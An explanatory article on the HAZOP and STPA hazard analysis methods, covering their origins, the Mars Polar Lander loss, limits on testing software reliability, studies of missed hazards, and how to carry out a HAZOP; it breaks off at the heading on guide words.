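# HAZOP and STPA: Two Methods for Finding Hazards in Complex Systems

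## Hazards, accidents and the two methods in outline

HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) and STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) are methods that engineers use to find out how a system could do serious harm, ideally while it is still a design and cheap to change. HAZOP originated in the British chemical industry in the 1960s and remains a standard tool there. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA some forty years later for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions, such as aircraft, cars and automated plants. Both methods are qualitative. They produce a list of things that could go wrong, with reasons but without probabilities.

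### Loss, hazard and risk

A loss is an outcome, such as death or injury, that the people with a stake in a system want to prevent. In their introductory STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) also count pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable. A safeguard is a device, rule or action that prevents a harmful event or limits its effects. Examples include a relief valve and a rule that two people must check a pipe connection before start-up.

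"Hazard" causes more confusion, because users of the two methods mean different things by it. In HAZOP, a hazard is a source of potential harm, so chlorine stored at a plant is a hazard even in a sound tank. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. Chlorine escaping from the plant is a hazard in this sense, even if the wind happens to carry it away from people, but chlorine in the tank is not, because the plant needs it there. Leveson and Thomas deliberately limit the term to states that the designers can influence and that the system should never enter. Engineers have some control over whether chlorine escapes, but none over the wind. By the same reasoning, Leveson and Thomas do not count "aircraft in flight" as a hazard. Eliminating the hazard therefore means removing the chlorine in HAZOP, but in STPA it may only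 mean keeping the chlorine contained.

Risk combines what can go wrong with how bad it would be and how likely it is. The textbook chapter *Identifying Hazards and Operational Problems* treats the distinction between hazard and risk as critical. A chlorine tank is the same hazard (in the HAZOP sense) in a desert as it is next to a school, but the risk is greater near the school because a leak could harm more people.

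The system under study usually includes more than equipment. Engineers call it a socio-technical system when they include the people, organisations and rules around the machinery, from operators and managers up to regulators and legislators. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, use the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, to show what an analyst misses by leaving them out. The plant had a vent scrubber, a flare tower, water spouts, a refrigeration system and alarms, and none of them worked when the gas escaped. These safeguards were not independent. If they had been, and each had been out of action one day in a hundred, all five would have been out together on one day in ten billion. Under financial pressure, the company had cut maintenance, hired less qualified staff and switched off the refrigeration. Auditors had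 noted many of these conditions two years earlier, but nobody fixed them.

### Where hazard identification comes in

Engineers usually start with a design, list its hazards and their causes, judge how severe and how frequent the consequences would be, and then estimate the risk. If the estimate is too high, they change the design and repeat the process. HAZOP and STPA are both methods for the listing stage. Because this stage comes early, a cause missing from the list will be missing from every calculation that follows.

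Three other tools often appear alongside HAZOP and STPA. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. A fault tree is a logic diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a numerical model of accident sequences, their frequencies and their consequences, and it often includes fault trees.

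STPA is meant to start somewhat earlier in a project than a full HAZOP. A full HAZOP needs detailed drawings, and the company that invented it placed it third in a series of hazard studies, after coarser studies during conception and specification. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning STPA at the concept stage, with a very rough model that the analysts refine as the design develops.

### The phenol plant and the origin of HAZOP

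In the 1960s Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, was scaling up its plants quickly, and some barely worked. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up.

In 1963 Ken Gee, a production manager at ICI, tried a management technique called critical examination on the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Critical examination normally means asking what the alternatives are to each step in a piece of work. The team came to ask instead how the plant could deviate from what the designers wanted at each point, and what would happen if it did. According to the account in The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, the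 exercise revealed many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

The phenol study could be counted as the first HAZOP or as a precursor. Crawley, who dates the study to 1964, considers it a precursor and dates the method itself to 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the fully developed version on a boiler plant.

People outside ICI heard of the method in 1974, when H. G. Lawley published the first paper on it in the open literature, "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis". That year the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first course outside ICI, with ICI tutors. The course filled up, as the Flixborough disaster had just happened at the Nypro chemical plant in England. Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser from 1968 to 1982, did much to spread the method and is sometimes wrongly credited with inventing it. His 1983 book, which grew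 out of the course notes, was the first formal publication to use the name HAZOP.

In a HAZOP, a team of people with different specialities goes through the drawings of a plant one section, or node, at a time. Each node has a design intent, such as carrying cooling water to a vessel at a stated rate. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow or temperature to produce deviations such as no flow, more flow or reverse flow. For every deviation that makes physical sense, the team discusses what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards are inadequate, the team assigns someone an action.

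### STAMP and the origin of STPA

Leveson developed STPA from an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she published in 2004 and set out at length in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP draws on systems theory, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another, which engineers first applied to missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s. STAMP is a set of assumptions about why losses happen. STPA is the procedure for applying those assumptions before a loss, and a related method called CAST applies them in investigations afterwards.

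An STPA starts from the losses and the hazards (in the STPA sense). The analysts then draw a control structure, a diagram showing which people or components give commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Each such case is an unsafe control action. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act that way or why a sound command might have no effect, and turn the results into design requirements.

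### Deviation from intent and inadequate control

HAZOP assumes that harm occurs when a plant departs from its design intent. Leveson and Thomas class it with fault trees among the methods that treat an accident as a chain of events. In their example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures the tank, and fragments injure someone. Under this model, an engineer prevents accidents by removing an event from the chain or putting a barrier between two events.

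STAMP replaces the chain of events with a control loop. Safety depends on constraints, such as "aircraft keep a minimum distance apart" or "toxic material stays inside the plant", and a loss follows when nothing enforces them adequately. The controller that should enforce them may be a person, a computer or a government agency. Each controller acts on a process model, a representation of the state of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps the model up to date. If the model is wrong, a controller that is working correctly can still give a disastrous command. STAMP also includes component failure as one of several ways to lose control.

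This rests on a distinction between reliability and safety. Leveson and Stephanopoulos define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified behaviour over time under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A system can have either without the other, and increasing reliability can even reduce safety. For example, widening the margin between a tank's working pressure and the pressure it can withstand makes the tank less likely to burst, but often adds new dangers of explosion if it does.

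Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and standard PRA rest on assumptions about causes that are "no longer complete", which is a weaker claim than saying the assumptions are false. Analysing a system piece by piece works if the pieces behave the same alone as together and do not feed back on one another. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical equipment met these conditions, at least approximately.

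This criticism fits HAZOP less well than FMEA. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson distinguishes scenarios that involve failures from scenarios that are unsafe, and places HAZOP where the two overlap. But as Leveson and Thomas note, a deviation need not be a failure. A pipe can carry too much flow while every pump and valve does exactly what its controls demand, and a HAZOP team working through "more flow" may well notice. The weak point of the deviation model is that it depends on a correct statement of intent. If that statement is wrong or incomplete, a system can do everything it specifies and still have an accident.

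### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The lander was to slow down with a parachute and then with descent engines. Its software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software relied on a magnetic sensor in each of the three legs to detect touchdown.

The review board behind JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA) worked out what probably happened:

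1. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres. The jolt tended to produce a false touchdown signal, typically lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two. The software stored the result.
3. At 40 metres, the height at which touchdown signals were supposed to start counting, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. It found none, because the false signal had long since died away.
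4. No line of code had cleared the stored result, so the software shut down the engines. The lander fell the remaining 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not confirm any of this, though it had "little doubt" about the probable cause. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice in simulated Martian conditions. Both times at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines.

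No component failed. The sensors gave false signals, as such sensors do, and engineers knew about this from tests. The engines stopped on command, and the software followed its written specification. In STAMP's terms, the process model was wrong because it had the lander on the ground, and the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* accordingly list the loss as inadequate control of descent speed.

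The board's findings make the example slightly more complicated than Leveson and Thomas's retelling, in which the software requirements simply left out the false signals. The requirements for the whole spacecraft did forbid any use of the sensor data until the last 12 metres (later 40), but engineers omitted that sentence when they wrote the software specification. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the spacecraft requirements, and whether there was a "deviation from intent" depends on which document a reviewer used. Leveson and Thomas also say the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early to even out the processor load, but the board found the instruction to do this in the spacecraft requirements.

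A JPL team had built a fault tree of the landing beforehand, and it included a premature touchdown signal. The team accepted the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing, and had no further concern about the signal. The loss of the lander is good evidence that a mission can fail even when every component performs to its specification, but it gives little support to the claim that only a control-based analysis could have given warning.

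The wider socio-technical system also contributed to the accident. The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder, and many of the developers worked 60-hour weeks. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and the team did not discuss the signal.

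### A small reactor

A batch reactor is far simpler than a spacecraft and is convenient for trying both methods. Thomas uses it to teach STPA in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, and Leveson and Stephanopoulos include a drawing of it that they adapted from Kletz.

A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor through the catalyst valve and sets off a chemical reaction, which produces heat and pressure. Vapour rises from the reactor into a reflux condenser, where cold water carries away heat and turns the vapour back into liquid, which returns to the reactor. The cooling-water valve sets how much water flows. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve opens and discharges the contents of the reactor into the open air to keep the vessel from bursting.

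A control computer opens and closes the catalyst valve and the cooling-water valve. It also receives signals from sensors that warn of trouble in various parts of the plant. The operator can start or stop the process through the computer and has a display of the plant's status.

Thomas names two losses for this plant: deaths from exposure to the toxic chemical, and economic loss. In STPA, the corresponding hazards are that the toxic chemical is released and that the plant cannot make its product. A HAZOP team would call the catalyst itself a hazard, even while it was still in its drum.

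## What a hazard analysis can show before risk can be quantified

After a HAZOP or an STPA, a team can describe much of what could go wrong and, to some extent, how bad it would be. It usually cannot say how likely each hazard is, and if the system depends on new software, the team may have no way to find out before the system goes into service. Engineers and regulators still have to decide whether to go ahead, so they need to know what they can conclude from a list of hazards without probabilities.

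### Showing that a path to harm exists

Suppose analysts studying the small reactor notice that the control computer could open the catalyst valve while the cooling-water valve is shut. The reaction would start with nothing to carry the heat away, and the relief valve would eventually release the toxic contents. The analysts can defend this finding using only the drawings and the program. To refute it, someone would have to identify something that prevents this sequence, such as an interlock, which blocks one action until another condition holds. Showing that the fault is rare would not be enough, because the analysts claimed only that it could happen.

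The finding also gives the designers a safety constraint (catalyst must not flow unless cooling water is flowing) and a test (hold the water valve shut, command the catalyst valve to open, and check that it stays closed). None of this requires a probability. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, a guide for staff who review power plant designs, similarly describes the result of a hazard analysis as a set of requirements and constraints that a third party can verify. The guide excludes risk quantification. It focuses on causes that lie in how organisations engineer their systems, which current practice does not control well enough for anyone to identify all the contributors.

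A hazard analysis can still report hazards that aren't real. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) call the share of reported hazards that turn out to be real "discrimination", and put it at about 90% for the Danish chemical plant they studied. But reviewers can check each reported hazard separately, and an error in one has little effect on the others.

A hazard analysis needs only one good example to prove that a path to harm exists. Completeness is harder to establish, because however many paths the analysis finds, there may be others. Systematic prompts help, but Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten operating companies, that a HAZOP team can consider every deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. For the same reason, Pasman and Rogers (2016)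 seem to go too far in *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* when they write that STPA's four questions about each command guarantee completeness.

Poor records make the problem worse. Some of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed recorded only the items that led to an action. A later reader cannot tell whether the team considered a deviation and was satisfied with the safeguards, or never thought of it.

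A list of hazards cannot support a claim that an event is rare or that the remaining risk is tolerable. British offshore operators, for example, must show that risks to personnel are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further improvement would require a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to the benefit. They cannot make that comparison without some idea of how much risk an improvement would remove. For this reason, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can, but concedes that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

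### Why new software often has no usable failure rate

To estimate a pump's failure rate, an engineer can look up how often similar pumps have failed. Software has no equivalent, because it does not wear out or break. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start, and that it either handles a given input correctly or does not. Failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment, and the same program may fail much less often at one site than at another.

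A new program has no operating record, and the records of other programs are a poor substitute. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They cannot say, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is much like building a fly-by-wire system. Engineers also cannot test software under exaggerated stress and conclude that it will cope with normal conditions, as they might with a bridge, because a particular combination of ordinary inputs can trigger a failure when more extreme inputs do not. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, digital technology also changes too quickly for a long operating history to build up.

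A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. If nothing is known about that chance beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds, after n successes in n projects, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the ninth product still has a 10% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because the projects are unlikely to be as similar as the model assumes.

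Engineers also cannot simply work out a failure rate from data on how a program was written. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on such methods because the available ones did not produce trustworthy results.

### The failure-free testing bound

The remaining option is to run the finished program for a long time and count the failures. The best possible result is none at all. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

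e^(−pT).

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the testers need a run so long that a program with rate p would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pT) = 0.05 gives pT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so

T ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
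| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The bottom row matters because critical equipment in civil aircraft must commonly meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, although Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement formally excludes software faults. The limit is less strict than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

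The classic sources for this limit are two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who knows nothing about the failure rate in advance, the probability that a program will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and anyone who wants an even chance of 10⁹ hours must first watch it run for 10⁹ hours. This is shorter than the 3 billion hours in the table because an even chance is a weaker requirement than 95% confidence. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In the paper's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe before the test that the program will run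 for a million hours.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculate how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the wait is about 1.1 million years if they test one copy and 114 years if they test ten thousand copies at once.

The 3/p figure depends on several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant. If it varies over the course of a mission, Butler and Finelli expect the testing to take even longer.
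- The test inputs resemble those in real use, in the same proportions.
- The testers recognise every failure. This is harder than it sounds. Testers who compared the Mars Polar Lander's program with its own written specification would probably have accepted the premature engine shutdown as correct.
- The program stays the same. If the developers fix a fault, they may introduce a worse one, so the earlier hours count only if there is good reason to trust the fix.

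### Attempts to shorten the test

Reliability tends to improve more slowly as developers fix faults, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data for a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to the reliability that aviation demands. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

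Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people who write programs separately do not make independent mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson (who later developed STPA) ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

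Testing is more practical for a system that seldom has to act, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The relevant measure is the probability p that the system fails on a given demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. By the same reasoning, the test requires about 3/p simulated demands without a failure, or 30,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁴. A simulator that runs one demand a minute can complete them in about three weeks.

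Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They expect the doubt to shift to whether the simulator and the means of judging the outputs can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, that some readers attributed to them, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

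Some practitioners conclude from the bound that asking for the probability of a design fault at all wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Others have used it to defend the existing practice of approving critical software according to how its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. Someone who recommends one set of development practices over another presumably thinks it will lead to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about probability. And a calculation that shows little ground for confidence in a flight control system is useful to have before anyone flies in it. This seems right, but a team with a new program and a deadline still has no failure rate to work with.

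### How many hazards analysts miss

Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Measuring how complete an analysis is is difficult because nobody can count the hazards that everyone has missed. Researchers have to use a substitute for the full list of hazards, such as the results of another analysis, a set of past accidents or the experience of running the plant.

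Taylor and colleagues followed one plant from design to start-up in 1980. The plant was a distillation unit, run by a programmable controller, for separating methanol from another organic product. The team, which included the engineer in charge of the design and the plant's safety officer, carried out a HAZOP on the drawings. It then did an "action error analysis", going through the operating procedure and considering what would happen if the operator made an error at each step, such as omitting it, taking it too early or doing it to the wrong object. Next, the team held a short session with a checklist based on some 2,000 accidents, and after that the safety officer carried out a round of checks.

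Together, these methods identified about 200 significant hazards from the diagrams. During commissioning, the engineers found about 20 more that nobody could have identified from the diagrams, so the desk work had found about 90% of the known total. One of the 20 was a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water because of how the fitters had laid out the pipes. Another involved an interlock that was supposed to stop the filling of a drum at 100 kg. The pointer on the scales swung past the sensor to 107 kg, and if the operator then pressed the button again, the interlock would no longer stop the flow.

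No single method came close to covering everything. The action error analysis led to 23 changes to the plant after the HAZOP was finished. The HAZOP team had not had the operating procedures, so it had overlooked possibilities such as a valve that is still open from the previous step.

The most alarming discovery at commissioning was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time, even when the kettle was full of boiling methanol. This violated the plant's rule that no single equipment failure or operating error could release liquid or cause a similar extreme event. The team had noticed the general problem during the design, but had worded the action ambiguously and made changes that only partly solved it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that after solving a safety problem, a team should analyse the solution again.

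The 90% figure is probably too high. It covers only the hazards found by the end of commissioning, and Taylor and colleagues call their work a "Half Term Report" that needs several years of operation to confirm it. Several years might not be enough, since Rushton and colleagues doubt that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would show that an offshore installation's emergency shutdown equipment was free of defects. The testing bound supports their doubt, because fifteen years without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about one every five years.

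Studies that compare analyses with real accidents give lower figures. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a 1985 dissertation from Finland, compared HAZOP with other methods of analysis and with accident reports. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that any of the methods had found, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. Comparison with other analyses seems to be an easier test, perhaps because analysts overlook some of the same hazards. Suokas attributes many of the omissions to HAZOP's search method, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm.

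Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They then judged which of the contributing factors an analyst would have identified with HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA or MORT, a method that concentrates on management oversight. The share was 55% overall, 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnoses of the state of the process (wrong process models, in STAMP's terms) were the hardest to identify. These figures pool four methods, so they don't measure HAZOP alone. They also depend on the researchers' judgments, which may have been too generous because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

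Accident investigations show how omissions happen, though not how often. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) reproduces a list of 17 ways a study can go wrong, with examples from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. At BP's Texas City refinery, the team did not consider start-up and shutdown. At another site, which later had a release of oleum (a very strong form of sulphuric acid), the team's drawings left out the emergency power supply. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the analysts did not identify the type of corrosion that later caused a failure.

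Much of what these teams missed was probably known to someone else. Pasman and Rogers distinguish such scenarios from those nobody has thought of. A better mix of people, more time and a search of accident databases can help teams find the known scenarios. For the unknown ones, they can only suggest making the plant and its organisation resilient enough to survive a surprise.

### Estimating the unseen hazards from two lists

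Without waiting for accidents, two teams that analyse the same system separately can estimate how many hazards both have missed from how many both found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. They catch, tag and release some animals, then count how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it has also found half of all the hazards there are, its list of 30 implies a total of 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain that neither team has found. In symbols, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards with m in common, then

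N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

and the estimated number that both have missed is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m.

Using the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many hazards both missed works only if the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one the first team found. Usually it is not, because some hazards are hard for everyone to see. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 50 hazards, and the two lists share 32 easy ones and 2 hard ones. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of shared hazards gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The teams have found 66 hazards between them, so the estimated number missing is about 8, but the actual number is 34.

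Hazards that neither team can find are a worse problem. If the drawings leave out a component, its hazards appear on neither list and do not affect n₁, n₂ or m. In the example with 40 and 30 hazards, the estimate would be 60 whether there were ten such hazards or a thousand.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams have complementary expertise, or if whoever compares the lists fails to notice that two entries describe the same hazard. But two teams with the same drawings, similar training and the same guide words are more likely to miss the same hazards, so it seems sensible to treat the result as a rough minimum.

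In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied the method to a real project in which two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, spent almost the same number of hours on the related safety tasks, and used HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through this phase of the project. Other auditors, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again at the end.

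| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had apparently found 85% to 88% of the hazards. Some of the hazards they missed were surprisingly ordinary, such as excessive vibration for one contractor and inadequate ventilation for the other.

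The final estimate implies that the two contractors together had missed less than one hazard, which is hard to believe. They shared a standard, a requirement and a main method, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. The improvement since the halfway stage is also ambiguous, because the number of different hazards on the two lists fell from 56 to 46. Either the contractors merged or dropped some entries as the designs developed, or the new auditors matched the entries differently. Matching took much judgement. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications where the other wrote "human error", and the total depends on whether this counts as one hazard or three.

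The comparison was still useful. It took few resources and showed that each contractor's list was incomplete, which neither contractor could have learned from its own list. The ministry told the winner about some of its potential omissions. Separate tests have examined how well analysts agree in general and whether one method finds more hazards than another.

### Ranking by severity alone

HAZOP teams often rank their findings with a matrix of severity and likelihood. Wu and Lind describe this as the usual way to decide which recommendations need prompt attention. If nobody can estimate likelihood, the team can rank by severity alone.

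There is a good case for ranking hazards by severity alone until their likelihood can be estimated from evidence. Severity depends largely on things that engineers know early, such as how much toxic material a vessel holds and how many people work nearby. If they guess at likelihood, they can rank a lethal hazard too low without any evidence. That is roughly what happened with the premature touchdown signal in the Mars Polar Lander's fault tree. Had the team ranked by severity alone, the signal might have stayed at the top of the list, because it could destroy the mission, until somebody showed what would prevent it.

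A team that ranks hazards by severity alone may spend its money on the wrong hazards. If one hazard would kill ten people once in a million years and another would kill one person once in a hundred years, the ranking puts the first hazard on top, although the second kills a thousand times as many people on average. The team also can't tell from the ranking when to stop adding safeguards, because a hazard that could kill ten people keeps its place however unlikely the safeguards make it.

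In some systems, hazards cannot be ranked by severity. For the nuclear safety systems that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide covers, the accident to prevent is always a release of radioactivity, which the guide puts in the highest severity class. Where outcomes do differ, analysts may disagree about how bad they are. Caseley and colleagues found that the two defence contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. In two cases, one contractor rated the outcome negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Some of the disagreement was reasonable, since one design used more toxic materials than the other.

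The Danish distillation team's rule about single failures gives a rough ranking of hazards without estimating probabilities. The team treated an accident that required two failures as less urgent than one that required only one. Where a failure seemed especially likely, the team demanded protection against two failures at once. This is a crude way to judge likelihood, and it works only if the failures are independent, which those of the safeguards at Bhopal were not, but it is better than treating every conceivable disaster alike. A team can also use failure records for the pumps and valves that have them and mark the likelihood of a software fault as unknown, which leaves gaps in the ranking but avoids presenting guesses as measurements.

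## How to carry out a HAZOP study

The general guide to HAZOP is IEC 61882, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), divides a study into definition, preparation, examination, and documentation and follow-up. IEC wrote it for many industries, so it calls a node a "part", a parameter a "property" and a safeguard a "control". The process-safety consultancy Primatech compared this edition with the 2001 edition in *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) and concluded that the best companies in the process industries already worked the way the new edition describes.

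Governments and companies also write their own guides. One of the more useful is *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, because it includes an example study of a fictional kerosene refinery, with the minutes.

### Scope, timing and drawings

A manager starts the study and agrees with the study leader on which equipment and modes of operation it will cover. The New South Wales Department of Planning wants teams to consider start-up, shutdown and, for a new plant, commissioning. In its own example, the department covers only normal operation and acknowledges that a full study might have led to more changes.

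Operability problems, such as a pump that could run dry, belong in the study too. According to the 2001 standard, a team could finish sooner by looking only for hazards. The 2016 edition drops this remark, presumably because operability problems are hard to keep out, as Primatech suggests. Finding them can also pay for the study. Wu and Lind mention a HAZOP of a gas plant in which the team incidentally found ways to raise the yield of natural gas liquids by 50%.

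Wu and Lind report that, according to IEC 61882, the best time for a HAZOP is just before the design is frozen. After that, changes become expensive. The team needs drawings that don't change during the study, so the designers issue a fixed version and put the resulting changes into the next one. The most important drawing is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows how the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments connect. Some companies also hold a coarse HAZOP earlier, and an "as-built" one just before commissioning to check that someone has dealt with the earlier actions.

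A team can only examine what it has drawings of. In *The Good, and Bad, carrying out retrospective HAZOP studies* (2016), Younes, a consultant at ABB, describes four studies that ABB led for a company with a gas terminal and offshore platforms in the southern North Sea. The teams found many errors in the P&IDs. Some equipment packages from outside suppliers had no diagrams, so the teams could not study them.

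### The team

The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends five to eight people. IEC's 2001 edition gave a range of four to seven, but the 2016 edition names no number and asks only that the team cover all the relevant knowledge. For the small reactor, a reasonable team would be:

- a leader with experience of HAZOP who did not design the plant and will not run it
- a recorder, so that the leader does not have to write while running the discussion
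- the process engineer, who explains what each part is for and how the reaction behaves
- the engineer responsible for the instruments and the control program
- an operator and someone from maintenance, who know what people really do on such plants.

At least one team member needs the authority to agree to expensive changes. Otherwise the team may spend time on recommendations that someone else rejects.

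It matters who fills these roles. The North Sea studies included an independent process engineer to give an outside view of the design. Younes noticed that this contribution got worse when a stand-in with no experience of the role took over for a while. Younes also found that no single operator could know every part of a large installation, and that the teams could have moved faster if they had arranged for others to attend when unfamiliar equipment came up.

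### Nodes and design intent

The leader usually divides the drawings into nodes before the first meeting. Each node should be small enough for the team to state what the node is meant to do. IEC advises smaller nodes where the system is complex or the risk seems high, and larger ones elsewhere to save time. Wu and Lind warn that the team is likely to miss causes and consequences if a node runs across several drawings. If the nodes are very small, the team repeats itself and has to trace almost every consequence into the next node.

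Two nodes are enough to illustrate the method. The first is the reactor's cooling-water line, from the water supply through the automatic valve to the condenser. The second is the catalyst line, from the supply vessel through the catalyst valve to the reactor.

The team then writes down the design intent of each node. IEC suggests describing an input from a source, an activity and an output to a destination, with quantities where possible. "Supply cooling water" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much water is enough. Suppose the designers want the line to carry 200 to 250 litres of water a minute from the main to the condenser, at no more than 20°C, from before the catalyst enters until the reactor has cooled. Then "less flow" means less than 200 litres a minute, and "late" means that the water starts after the catalyst begins to enter. For the catalyst line, suppose the intent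 is to deliver 50 kg to the reactor at no more than 2 kg a minute, and nothing before or after.

### Guide words

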